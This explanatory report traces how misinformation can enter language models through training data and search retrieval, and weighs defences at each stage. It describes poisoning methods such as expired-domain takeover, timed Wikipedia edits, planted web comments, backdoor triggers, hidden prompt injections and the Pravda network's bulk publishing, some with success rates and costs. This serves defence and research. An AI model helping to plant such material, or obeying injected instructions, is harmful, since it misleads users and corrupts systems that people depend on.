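# Where misleading information can enter an AI model, and the defences at each stage

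## How text reaches a language model and where it can be tampered with

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their answers draw on the enormous amount of writing the developer used to train the model, and often also on documents that the surrounding software fetches while the model is answering. People who want a chatbot to repeat a false or slanted claim can try to plant it in either source. Such material is usually called misinformation, which *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines as "false or misleading information regardless of intent". This definition covers slanted pages even when no sentence in them is strictly false.

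Suppose a website falsely states that a small town's drinking water failed a safety test last spring. This claim can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways.

### The route through training

One route begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves copies. Developers of language models run their own crawlers, and many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The saved pages are full of menus, advertisements and near-copies of other pages. During data curation, developers use software to extract the readable text, discard pages that are in unwanted languages or appear to be of poor quality, and remove duplicates.

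OpenAI's help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists sources of training material besides the web, including partner organisations and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The company also increasingly uses synthetic data, which its own models help to produce. It filters out material such as hate speech, adult content and spam. Falsehoods are understandably not among the examples, since software can often recognise spam from its form, but recognising a false statement about a town's water requires knowledge of the town.

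Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, short units that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training phase, the model repeatedly guesses the next token. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which the model has to complete. Early guesses are close to random. The training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the actual continuation becomes more likely. If the sentence about the water is in the corpus, training on it also changes the weights very slightly. Data poisoning is the placing of material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of training tokens or documents that the attacker supplied.

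Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and is hard to talk to. OpenAI (2023) explains that the base model of GPT-4, when asked to write a story about a princess, would usually just extend the sentence. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using much less material than pretraining. People write sample answers or rate answers the model has produced, and further training pushes the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. Business customers can then fine-tune the model by training it a little more on their own examples. These smaller datasets are easier to inspect than the web, but each example makes up a far larger share of the dataset.

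### The route through search

The other route does not change the model's weights. A search provider crawls the web too, and builds an index, a catalogue that matches queries with pages. When a user asks about the town's water, the chatbot's software can send a query to that index, take text from the highest-ranked pages and place it in the model's context. The context is all the text the model processes before it answers, including the user's question and the standing instructions of whoever built the product. This process is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation in the technical literature. The documents may also come from a company's own files.

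A false page may rank high in search results when few reliable pages cover its topic, because it has little competition. Such a topic is called a data void, and a small town's water supply could well be one.

Some assistants also have a saved memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations and later puts them back into the context. A false claim in those notes can remain there after the page it came from is gone. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools such as a web browser, can also carry a false claim forward, because the text fetched in one step becomes input to the next.

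Some AI companies use separate robots for the two routes. Anthropic has one crawler that collects possible training material (ClaudeBot), another that improves its search results (Claude-SearchBot), and a robot that opens pages when needed to answer a user's question (Claude-User). OpenAI has a similar division, but if a site allows both its training crawler and its search crawler, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. One visit to the false page could then supply both routes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began sorting robots into similar categories (search, agent and training) in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*.

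### Why the same claim behaves differently in the weights and on a page

A model's parametric memory is the set of facts it can reproduce from its weights alone, as surveys such as *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) use the term. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes attacks that recover some passages of training text word for word, so the statement in OpenAI's help article that its models keep no copies of that text is a little too simple. Still, a model has no separate entry for each fact that an engineer could look up and delete. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a proposal for keeping facts outside the model, notes that removing or changing a particular fact typically takes additional training or special methods, which often weaken the model's general abilities somewhat.

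Engineers can edit facts in the weights directly, but an edit may fail to update other facts that follow logically from the edited one, as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out. It may also change facts that the engineers didn't intend to edit, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls a ripple effect. Attackers also face difficulties in planting false facts in the weights. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, a model reliably recalls only facts that appeared in varied forms during training, and a model that has learned "A is B" does not automatically answer that B is A.

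A claim on a retrieved page can affect a chatbot's answers without the model being trained on it or seeing it repeated. This can happen as soon as the search index lists the page, but only for questions that lead the search there. The chatbot can link to the page so readers can check it. Once the page leaves the index, the claim should disappear from answers too, unless a saved memory has kept it. A claim in the model's weights is available to every product that runs on the model, and has no source attached.

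A retrieved page may also contradict what the model learned in training. Augenstein calls this a "context-memory conflict", and uses "intra-memory conflict" for cases where the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. Models often ignore a document that contradicts what they learned in pretraining, but sometimes they follow it. Retrieving a correct page therefore does not reliably correct a false claim planted in the training data, nor does sound training reliably protect a model from a false page.

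### Claims, instructions and backdoors

The sentence about the water is a misleading claim. It is written for any reader, and it does harm when the model uses it as information.

A hidden instruction, technically called indirect prompt injection, is text addressed to the model itself. For example, a web page could contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI systems to leave the town's official test results out of their answers. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The page and the developer's instructions arrive as one run of text, and nothing in the format prevents the model from treating a sentence in the page as an instruction.

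A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor might answer ordinary questions about the water correctly and give the false answer only when the phrase is present. A claim in the training data needs no trigger and is closer to what NIST calls targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries.

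These differences matter because a defence against one can miss the others entirely. A detector for hidden instructions looks for commands, and the sentence about the water contains none. A developer can train a model to disregard instructions in retrieved pages, but can hardly train it to disregard the statements in them, since it fetches the pages for those statements. Filters for strange strings are more likely to catch many backdoors than to catch a claim in ordinary prose. The same seems to hold for rewriting, in which a model rephrases web text before another model trains on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting removes the less natural kinds of planted text but leaves most plain claims in place.

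Defences against false claims can also miss backdoors. A fact-checker that would catch the false sentence would find no claim to check in a backdoor that pairs a trigger with gibberish. Standard tests of a finished model can miss backdoors too, because the behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) explains. A false claim is easier to find in this respect, provided someone thinks to ask about the town.

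NIST classifies the poisoning of a retrieval system's documents as indirect prompt injection, while Wei and colleagues list poisoned evidence and prompt injection separately. Separating them is more useful for misleading content, because a document can influence an answer through its statements alone, without giving the model any instructions.

### Who can tamper, and who is in control

Attackers differ mainly in what they can access. Those with the least access can only publish on the web. Graf and colleagues assume such an attacker, who cannot access the developer's code, data or weights or choose which pages a crawler visits, and so can influence the training data only indirectly and with no guarantee of success. This attacker need not own a website, because many sites let strangers post comments, and can test a text on publicly released filtering tools before posting it. A model may also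 retrieve the same page through a web search. Publishing large amounts of slanted content in the hope that language models will train on it or retrieve it is called LLM grooming.

Suppliers of data or ratings are closer to the model. They include companies that license datasets, contractors who write sample answers, people who rate answers, and users whose conversations or feedback go into later training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors, but notes that the practicality of this is less well studied. A firm that supplies a ready-made model has even more power. NIST notes that backdoors in such a model can persist after the customer fine-tunes it.

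An insider is an employee of the developer, or an intruder with an employee's access. Insiders may be able to add examples after screening, change the training code or alter the weights directly, and filtering web pages doesn't prevent any of these.

Authority over the path is just as divided, and nobody oversees the whole of it.

| Point on the path | Who controls it | What the controller decides |
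|---|---|---|
| Web page | Site owner | What appears on the page, whether strangers may post, which crawlers to turn away |
| Crawl | Crawler operator: the developer or an archive such as Common Crawl | Which pages to collect, and when |
| Curation, pretraining and post-training | Developer | What to filter out, whom to hire for answers and ratings, when to retrain |
| Search index | Search provider, sometimes the developer itself | Which pages to list and how to rank them |
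| Context at the time of the answer | Deployer, the organisation that offers the model in a product | Which sources to admit, how to present them to the model, what to save in memory |

Site owners have the most visible controls, but these are among the least useful for keeping misleading text out of a model. An owner can use robots.txt, a file of requests to visiting crawlers, to ask specific ones to stay away. Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) recounts that in late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a shared signal asking AI companies not to train on a site's content. Anthropic began recognising it on 30 October, and OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement it in the coming months. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply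 when its software opens a page at a user's request. The larger problem is that an owner who spreads false claims wants crawlers to visit. If careful publishers opt out and propagandists do not, the remaining text could even get worse, though how much would depend on who uses the signal.

### Four families of defence

Developers can screen data after the crawl and before the training run. Screening adds checks for false, hostile or manipulated material to ordinary curation, and developers can apply similar checks to post-training data. The amount of data makes screening persistently difficult. NIST says that poisoned data may be very difficult to detect in a large corpus. Stricter filters also usually have a higher false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. At web scale, even a small rate means discarding a great deal of good text.

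Hygiene in the training pipeline covers every stage from collecting data to releasing the model. It relies on provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, and on limits to who may change data, code or weights. Lists of precautions such as *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, focus heavily on these measures. Hygiene is the main defence against dishonest suppliers and insiders, but it does not establish whether the data is true, since a false page can have an accurate record of its origin.

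Safeguards around retrieval act between the search index and the answer, controlling which pages the software fetches, how it weighs sources against each other and how it marks outside text before the model processes it. Unlike screening of last year's training data, they can respond to a page published this morning, but they do not remove anything from the model's weights.

Behavioural monitoring checks a model's answers before and after release. It relies mainly on behavioural audits, which systematically test what a model says without requiring knowledge of its training data. An audit can therefore detect a false claim from either route, and outsiders can carry one out, but it covers only the questions the testers ask. The testers must also work out where a false answer came from, because the repair depends on the source. A search provider can drop a page from its index, whereas a claim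 in the weights may require further training.

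## From a web page to the training corpus

A false page can change a model's weights only if a copy of it gets into the training corpus, and most web pages never do. Many early studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data, and measured the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get material into a dataset.

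### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, some dataset maintainers publish little more than a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from the original sites. The user may then receive something different from what the maintainer saw. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

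The researchers examined ten datasets of images, most of them with captions, and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular ones, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had lapsed by then. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and served no images from them. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner could have tampered with. They searched for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

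Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contains when it is copied. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order on known dates, so the researchers could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. They combined this with records of how quickly editors had reverted past edits, and estimated that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. The estimates for many other languages were higher, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. The researchers based these figures on edit histories and changed no articles themselves. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

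Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each attack. To guard against expired domains, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The user's software then discards any download that does not match. Maintainers of six datasets adopted this defence. It stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards many harmless images, because site owners often resize and re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

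The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could no longer predict when a given article would be copied. About 89.5% of articles would then be safe from an edit that editors find within the average 2.5 hours. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot's release and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change helps as much with articles that few people watch, or in languages with few moderators.

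These defences protect against tampering at a particular moment, but not against content that was false all along. The hash will still match if the sentence about the town's water was already on the page when the maintainer first visited, and a day's delay won't help unless an editor notices the sentence.

### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl supplies far more training text than Wikipedia, and the same defences are hard to apply to it. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted earlier version to compare a new page with, and that no group of editors could correct the whole web. Common Crawl does save the pages themselves, so someone who buys a lapsed domain cannot alter the copies it already holds.

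Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 release contains 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's blog. The crawler can't fetch everything, so Common Crawl ranks addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. The crawler is therefore unlikely to collect a new site that nobody links to, whatever it publishes. Common Crawl doesn't change its copy of a page after saving it, so if the owner of a false page corrects it a week later, the old version stays in the archive.

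The crawler obeys robots.txt, which may tilt the collection towards unreliable sites. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy of news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. The gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites disallowed any AI crawler.

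It is unclear how much these opt-outs affect what a model learns. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that respecting them has almost no effect on a model's general knowledge. That is plausible, since well-known facts appear on many pages. But a claim about one town's water may appear on only a few, and if the local newspaper opts out, the false page could be the only account that Common Crawl collects.

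*Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), which Common Crawl published for people who want their sites to be visible to AI systems, states: "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." This is slightly too strong, because some developers also run their own crawlers. Assuming that a page in the crawl is also in the model would be a much bigger mistake, because developers discard most of Common Crawl's data.

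### What ordinary curation removes

Most leading companies keep the details of their data curation private. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each step for a corpus called Dolma 3. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long documents, and text with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. They also removed everything that a language classifier did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

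Duplicates made up most of the remainder. Removing exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages repeated across the collection, such as standard headers and footers, leaving 9.7 billion.

Deduplication makes some kinds of planting harder. A publisher who puts the same article on fifty sites gains little, because the developers keep only one copy. But when several versions of a page differ slightly, the developers keep the one that Common Crawl saved most recently. If a stranger added a false comment to an old page last month, the developers would probably keep the version with the comment and discard the clean one.

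The developers then scored each document for quality, using a program they had trained to distinguish ordinary web text from examples of good text, which included plain-language answers to questions and conversations with chatbots. A high score therefore means that a document resembles a helpful explanation. A clear, well-organised but false account of why the town's water is unsafe could easily score higher than the laboratory's table of results. The developers also repeated some high-scoring documents in the final training mix, so the false account might appear there more than once.

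None of these steps involves checking whether a claim is true. They remove false text when it is also badly written, repetitive, in the wrong language or on a blocked site.

### The odds for a planted comment

An outsider can also put text on pages that already have a good chance of surviving curation, by posting comments on them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would reach a training corpus, using a calculation that they call HALFLIFE:

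P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the probability that a crawled page has a place where outsiders can post. P(captured) is the probability that a comment on such a page remains after software extracts the readable text. P(not filtered) is the probability that the extracted page passes curation. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step, so multiplying them gives the probability that a crawled page passes all three.

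For the first value, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the extraction tool that the Olmo developers used. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, and 71.9% of them remained in the extracted text. The researchers then ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages at each of these steps.

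| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages, and the final probability that a page enters the corpus is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, slightly more than its own figures produce. To get 250 pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 (250 divided by 0.00134). Graf and colleagues chose 250 because earlier experiments had planted backdoors with that many documents. Planting a plain false claim may take a different number.

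An attempt on 187,000 pages would place comments on only about 6,300 of them. Most of the pages have no comment section, and software can skip those, which reduces the work.

But not every page with a comment system accepts comments from strangers. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages, about 23%, let people post without an account. Applying that share to the main estimate lowers it to about 0.03%, which means the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. This correction is rough because the two counts use different samples. Attackers would do better if they registered accounts and worse if moderators or spam filters caught their comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider within reach of automated posting.

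They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, to show that comments could affect more of a corpus than the attack Carlini and colleagues studied. But the 0.13% is a share of the pages an attacker tries, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after curation, so planted comments would outnumber Wikipedia articles only if someone tried an enormous part of the web. Wikipedia's small share is also a weak reason for dismissing the Wikipedia attack. If the number of planted documents matters more than their share, as the experiments with 250 documents suggest, then 6.5% of Wikipedia's 6.67 million documents in Dolma 3 would be more than 430,000, far more than an attacker would need.

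### Why the filters miss planted comments

The filters in this test removed most of the pages, but not because of the planted text. This is clearest for the English filter, which probably removed mainly pages in other languages, since 40.4% of pages passed it and Burns puts the English share of a recent crawl at roughly 41%. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant.

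The filters score whole documents, so a comment of about forty words hardly changes the score of a long page, and its chances of passing depend mostly on the page around it. In one test, a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. The researchers also had a model reword comments over several rounds, using the results of each round to improve the next, but survival did not rise significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because access to the public filtering tools gave their simulated attacker little advantage. It also means that tuning the quality filter would do little to stop planted comments unless it rejected many good pages too.

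The text can affect models once it is in the corpus. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on such material, the models came to favour the companies it promoted.

The whole estimate rests on simulation, and its order of magnitude is more useful than the exact figure. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers posted nothing on them and tested the posting step only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data. The figure therefore does not account for moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives, or for protections against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page. It also describes a single open pipeline. A company with a different crawler or stricter filters could have a much lower rate, or a higher one if it keeps more languages.

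### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertising networks will place text on other people's pages for a fee, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements when they examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which are filled only when a visitor's browser runs a script that contacts the network and fetches the winning bidder's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and does not run scripts, so its copy does not include these advertisements.

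Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers visited 10,000 of the pages again with one that did. About three quarters of the slots then filled with frames, which are separate documents displayed inside the page. Browsers keep their contents apart from the page for security reasons, so the advertisements were still missing from the page's text. Ordinary text appeared in 5.6% of slots, but it consisted of topic links generated by Google and stray pieces of code, not text from advertisers. The study did not cover sponsored articles. Site owners publish these as part of their own pages, so the mechanisms described here would not keep them out of a corpus.

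Rewriting web pages with a model before training can also remove planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages with planted text that had passed the filters. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived on only 1.2% of the pages, and word-for-word repetitions, planted to make a model repeat its instructions, on 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived on 65.3%.

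This happens because the rewriting model has to keep a paragraph's meaning while changing its wording. That preserves a claim but tends to break a backdoor, which usually depends on exact wording. In planted text that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the researchers found that the answer survived on 70.0% of the pages and the trigger on 6.7%. Rewriting might even help the sentence about the water a little, by turning a clumsy comment into something that reads like an encyclopedia.

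### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

HALFLIFE estimates what an attacker could do. The best-documented real publisher of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of websites that only republish material from Russian state media, official sites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Nelly P. (2026) reports in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* that CheckFirst, a firm that tracks disinformation, had counted 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages by 28 October 2026. The sites were adding around 18,000 articles a day.

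The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the network has kept publishing. For general web data, Carlini and colleagues raised the idea of trusting only material that appears on many different sites. The Pravda network is so large that it could meet that condition by itself, unless a developer knew that its sites belonged together.

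Earlier investigations had mostly looked at Pravda articles that chatbots found through search. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* examined how such articles could reach models through training data. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

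Part of the explanation is that the site is easy to crawl, because it publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages for crawlers. DFRLab thinks that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rank the site higher. Links from other sites could have contributed to this if the ranking is based on links. In March 2025, CheckFirst counted over 1,900 links to the Pravda sites on Wikipedia alone, across 44 language editions. Nobody has shown that these links caused the increase.

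The audit doesn't establish DFRLab's conclusion that the 40,000 pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It counted pages in the archive before any developer had filtered them, and deduplication should remove many of them, because the network copies its articles from elsewhere. The number is also tiny beside the two billion pages of a single crawl. The concern is more convincing for narrow topics, or for languages with little other text, where a few hundred surviving pages could be a large part of what a model learns.

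To find out whether propaganda had reached an actual model, DFRLab used a text-completion test. The researchers gave a base model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A base model suits this test because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. They chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta has released publicly. The results varied a great deal between operations:

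| Publisher | What DFRLab found in Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT, Russian state media | One article from January 2023 on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine, saved at least 17 times that year | The article, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Article pages saved as empty shells | Nothing from these pages |
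| Press releases hosted on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release from Chinese state television, almost word for word |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English-language pages | Not testable, because most of them are newer than the model's training data |

Common Crawl missed the Glassbridge articles for the same reason it missed the advertisements. Their text appears only after a browser runs a script, so the crawler saved the pages without it. The press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, so the crawler could read them. The sites' designers probably never considered this difference.

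A successful completion is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, since a model is very unlikely to guess a long article word for word. It does not show where the developer got the text. DFRLab attributes the RT result to the repeated archiving in Common Crawl, but a developer who removes duplicates may have kept only one of those 17 copies, and other websites may have republished the article. A chatbot that can complete an article from its opening sentence will not necessarily repeat the article's claims when answering an ordinary question.

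A failed completion is much weaker evidence of whether a model trained on a page, because models tend to memorise text they have seen many times and can train on a page once without being able to recite it. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result to show that presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model trains on a page, which is true in general because developers discard so much of the archive. In this case, Meta may have filtered out the 10,000 pages, or the model may have trained on some of them and kept no exact copy.

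Studying the Pravda pages themselves will require a newer model, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab notes that few developers release base models the size of Llama 3.1.

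## Screening training data for false or hostile content

Ordinary quality filters score how a document is written, not whether it is true. The sentences "The town's water failed its safety test last spring" and "The town's water passed its safety test last spring" have the same grammar, length and tone, so a filter that scores these features will rate them almost equally. Finding out which sentence is true requires the laboratory's records, which are outside the document.

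In the tests by Graf and colleagues, the page with the planted comment about gravity in Australia scored nearly 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

A filter for truth would have to compare each claim with something reliable. A language model could check claims about gravity this way, because thousands of pages in its training data explain it, but it has probably learned about a particular town's water only from the pages being checked. Comparison also misses slanted text that contains no false sentences, and it can wrongly flag a page that quotes a false claim to refute it. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on indirect signs, such as who could have written the text or how it differs from the rest of the corpus.

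### What the main screens examine

| Screen | What it examines | What it flags or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | The page's address | Every page on a listed site |
| Provenance-aware filter | Who could have written on the page | Pages where strangers can post without an account |
| Comment-aware extraction | Which part of the page a passage comes from | Comments, for removal or stricter filtering |
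| Snapshot comparison | Copies of one page from successive crawls | Text that appeared between crawls |
| Word-frequency test | Word counts in the dataset and in a trusted one | Documents containing suspiciously common words |
| Clustering of embeddings | A numerical summary of each document's meaning | Documents that form a separate group or lie far from the rest |
| Trained classifier | The document's text | Documents that resemble labelled bad examples |
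| LLM judge | The text, plus written instructions on what to look for | Documents that a language model rates as suspicious |
| Paraphrasing | The document's text | Flags nothing, but rewrites every document |

A domain blocklist works well once someone has identified the sites. A developer with a list of the Pravda network's 88 websites could drop all their pages without examining any. The list would miss new sites, as well as other sites that republish the same articles. It also can't exclude a false comment on a respectable newspaper's site without excluding the newspaper's articles too.

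Graf and colleagues propose defending against planted comments by handling a page's comments separately from its main text. The extraction software could remove all comments, or pass them through separate filters for quality or age so that the rest of the page no longer affects a comment's score. Removing all comments would be the most reliable option, but the developer would also lose the many useful answers found in comments and forum replies.

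They also suggest flagging pages with open comment forms, or giving such pages less weight. Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. An active comment section changes between almost any two crawls, so this comparison would mostly flag ordinary conversation. It seems more useful for an old page that gets a new comment after years without any. The researchers did not test any of these measures.

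Website operators could reduce the problem before the crawl by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. WordPress accounts for about 79% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found open comment forms, so changing its default settings could have a large effect.

Other screens compare the documents in a dataset with each other or with a trusted dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested several of these on collections of short questions and answers. Their word-frequency test calculates a ratio for each word:

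ratio = share of the word in the suspect dataset ÷ (share of the word in a trusted dataset + a small constant)

The constant prevents division by zero when the trusted dataset lacks the word. The test removes every example containing a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that the test would flag at most 5% of a clean dataset. On a known backdoor dataset with the invented word "BadMagick" as its trigger, the test removed all the poisoned examples and no others. The sentence about the water contains only common words, and a few copies of it would hardly change their frequencies.

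An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clustering, which groups documents with similar embeddings, can reveal documents that promote the same thing in different words, which a word count might miss. Clustering is much less likely to reveal a single comment inside a long page.

A trained classifier finds text similar to its labelled examples, so it needs examples of the attack. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to look for suspicious text, can work without them. Draganov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini examine up to 1,000 random samples, describe any suspicious theme, and then check every sample against that description. This found all the "BadMagick" examples too, but it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Running a large model on every page of a web-scale corpus would also be expensive.

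Paraphrasing is useful mainly against attacks that depend on exact wording.

### A base-rate example

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 planted ones, and a hypothetical filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents.

| | Planted documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | 999,999,750 |
| Removed | 225 | about 10 million |
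| Left in the corpus | 25 | about 990 million |

Only about one in 44,000 flagged documents is planted. Checking all the flagged documents by hand is hardly practical, because a person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years. The developer would therefore have to discard everything the filter flagged.

Removing pages by mistake can do more harm than losing the same amount of text at random, because a filter's mistakes are concentrated in certain subjects. A filter for false health claims would probably make most of its mistakes on pages about health, including pages that correct those claims. Losing a random 1% of a corpus would do little harm, since ordinary curation already discards far more.

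Running a second filter on only the flagged documents can reduce the number of harmless documents lost. If the second filter has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the loss falls from 10 million harmless documents to 100,000. However, the second filter also clears a tenth of the planted documents that the first one caught, so about 48 remain in the corpus instead of 25.

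An attacker who expects a single filter that catches 90% of planted documents can compensate by planting ten times as many. By the HALFLIFE estimate, getting 2,500 documents through curation would then take attempts on about 1.9 million pages instead of 187,000. The extra work may be enough to deter some attackers but not a well-funded campaign.

### Filtering a recognisable subject

Filtering works much better when the unwanted text has a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of language models by removing it from the pretraining data. They measured success with questions on related but less dangerous biology.

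The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched the corpus for these terms, which takes little computing power, and accepted the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could examine the rest and restore the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

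O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, a total of 8.4% of the main corpus. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers found no loss on general tests. The filtered models also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much of this training.

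This approach is harder to apply to false claims. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the models to know as little as possible about a subject, so it mattered little if the filter also removed accurate or harmless documents. A developer who screens out the false sentence about the water wants to keep the true one, but a filter for the town's name and "water test" would remove both.

How well filtering works also seems to depend on the kind of content. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against general tendencies, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. If they are right, filtering would work better against a specific false claim than against a general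 slant, such as a habit of describing one government favourably.

When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the context, the filtered models used it and answered well, so filtered information could still reach a model through search.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to make the models even less capable. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and training on the false documents often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that changing each document separately produced scattered errors rather than a coherent false belief. An attacker who plants unrelated falsehoods could have the same problem.

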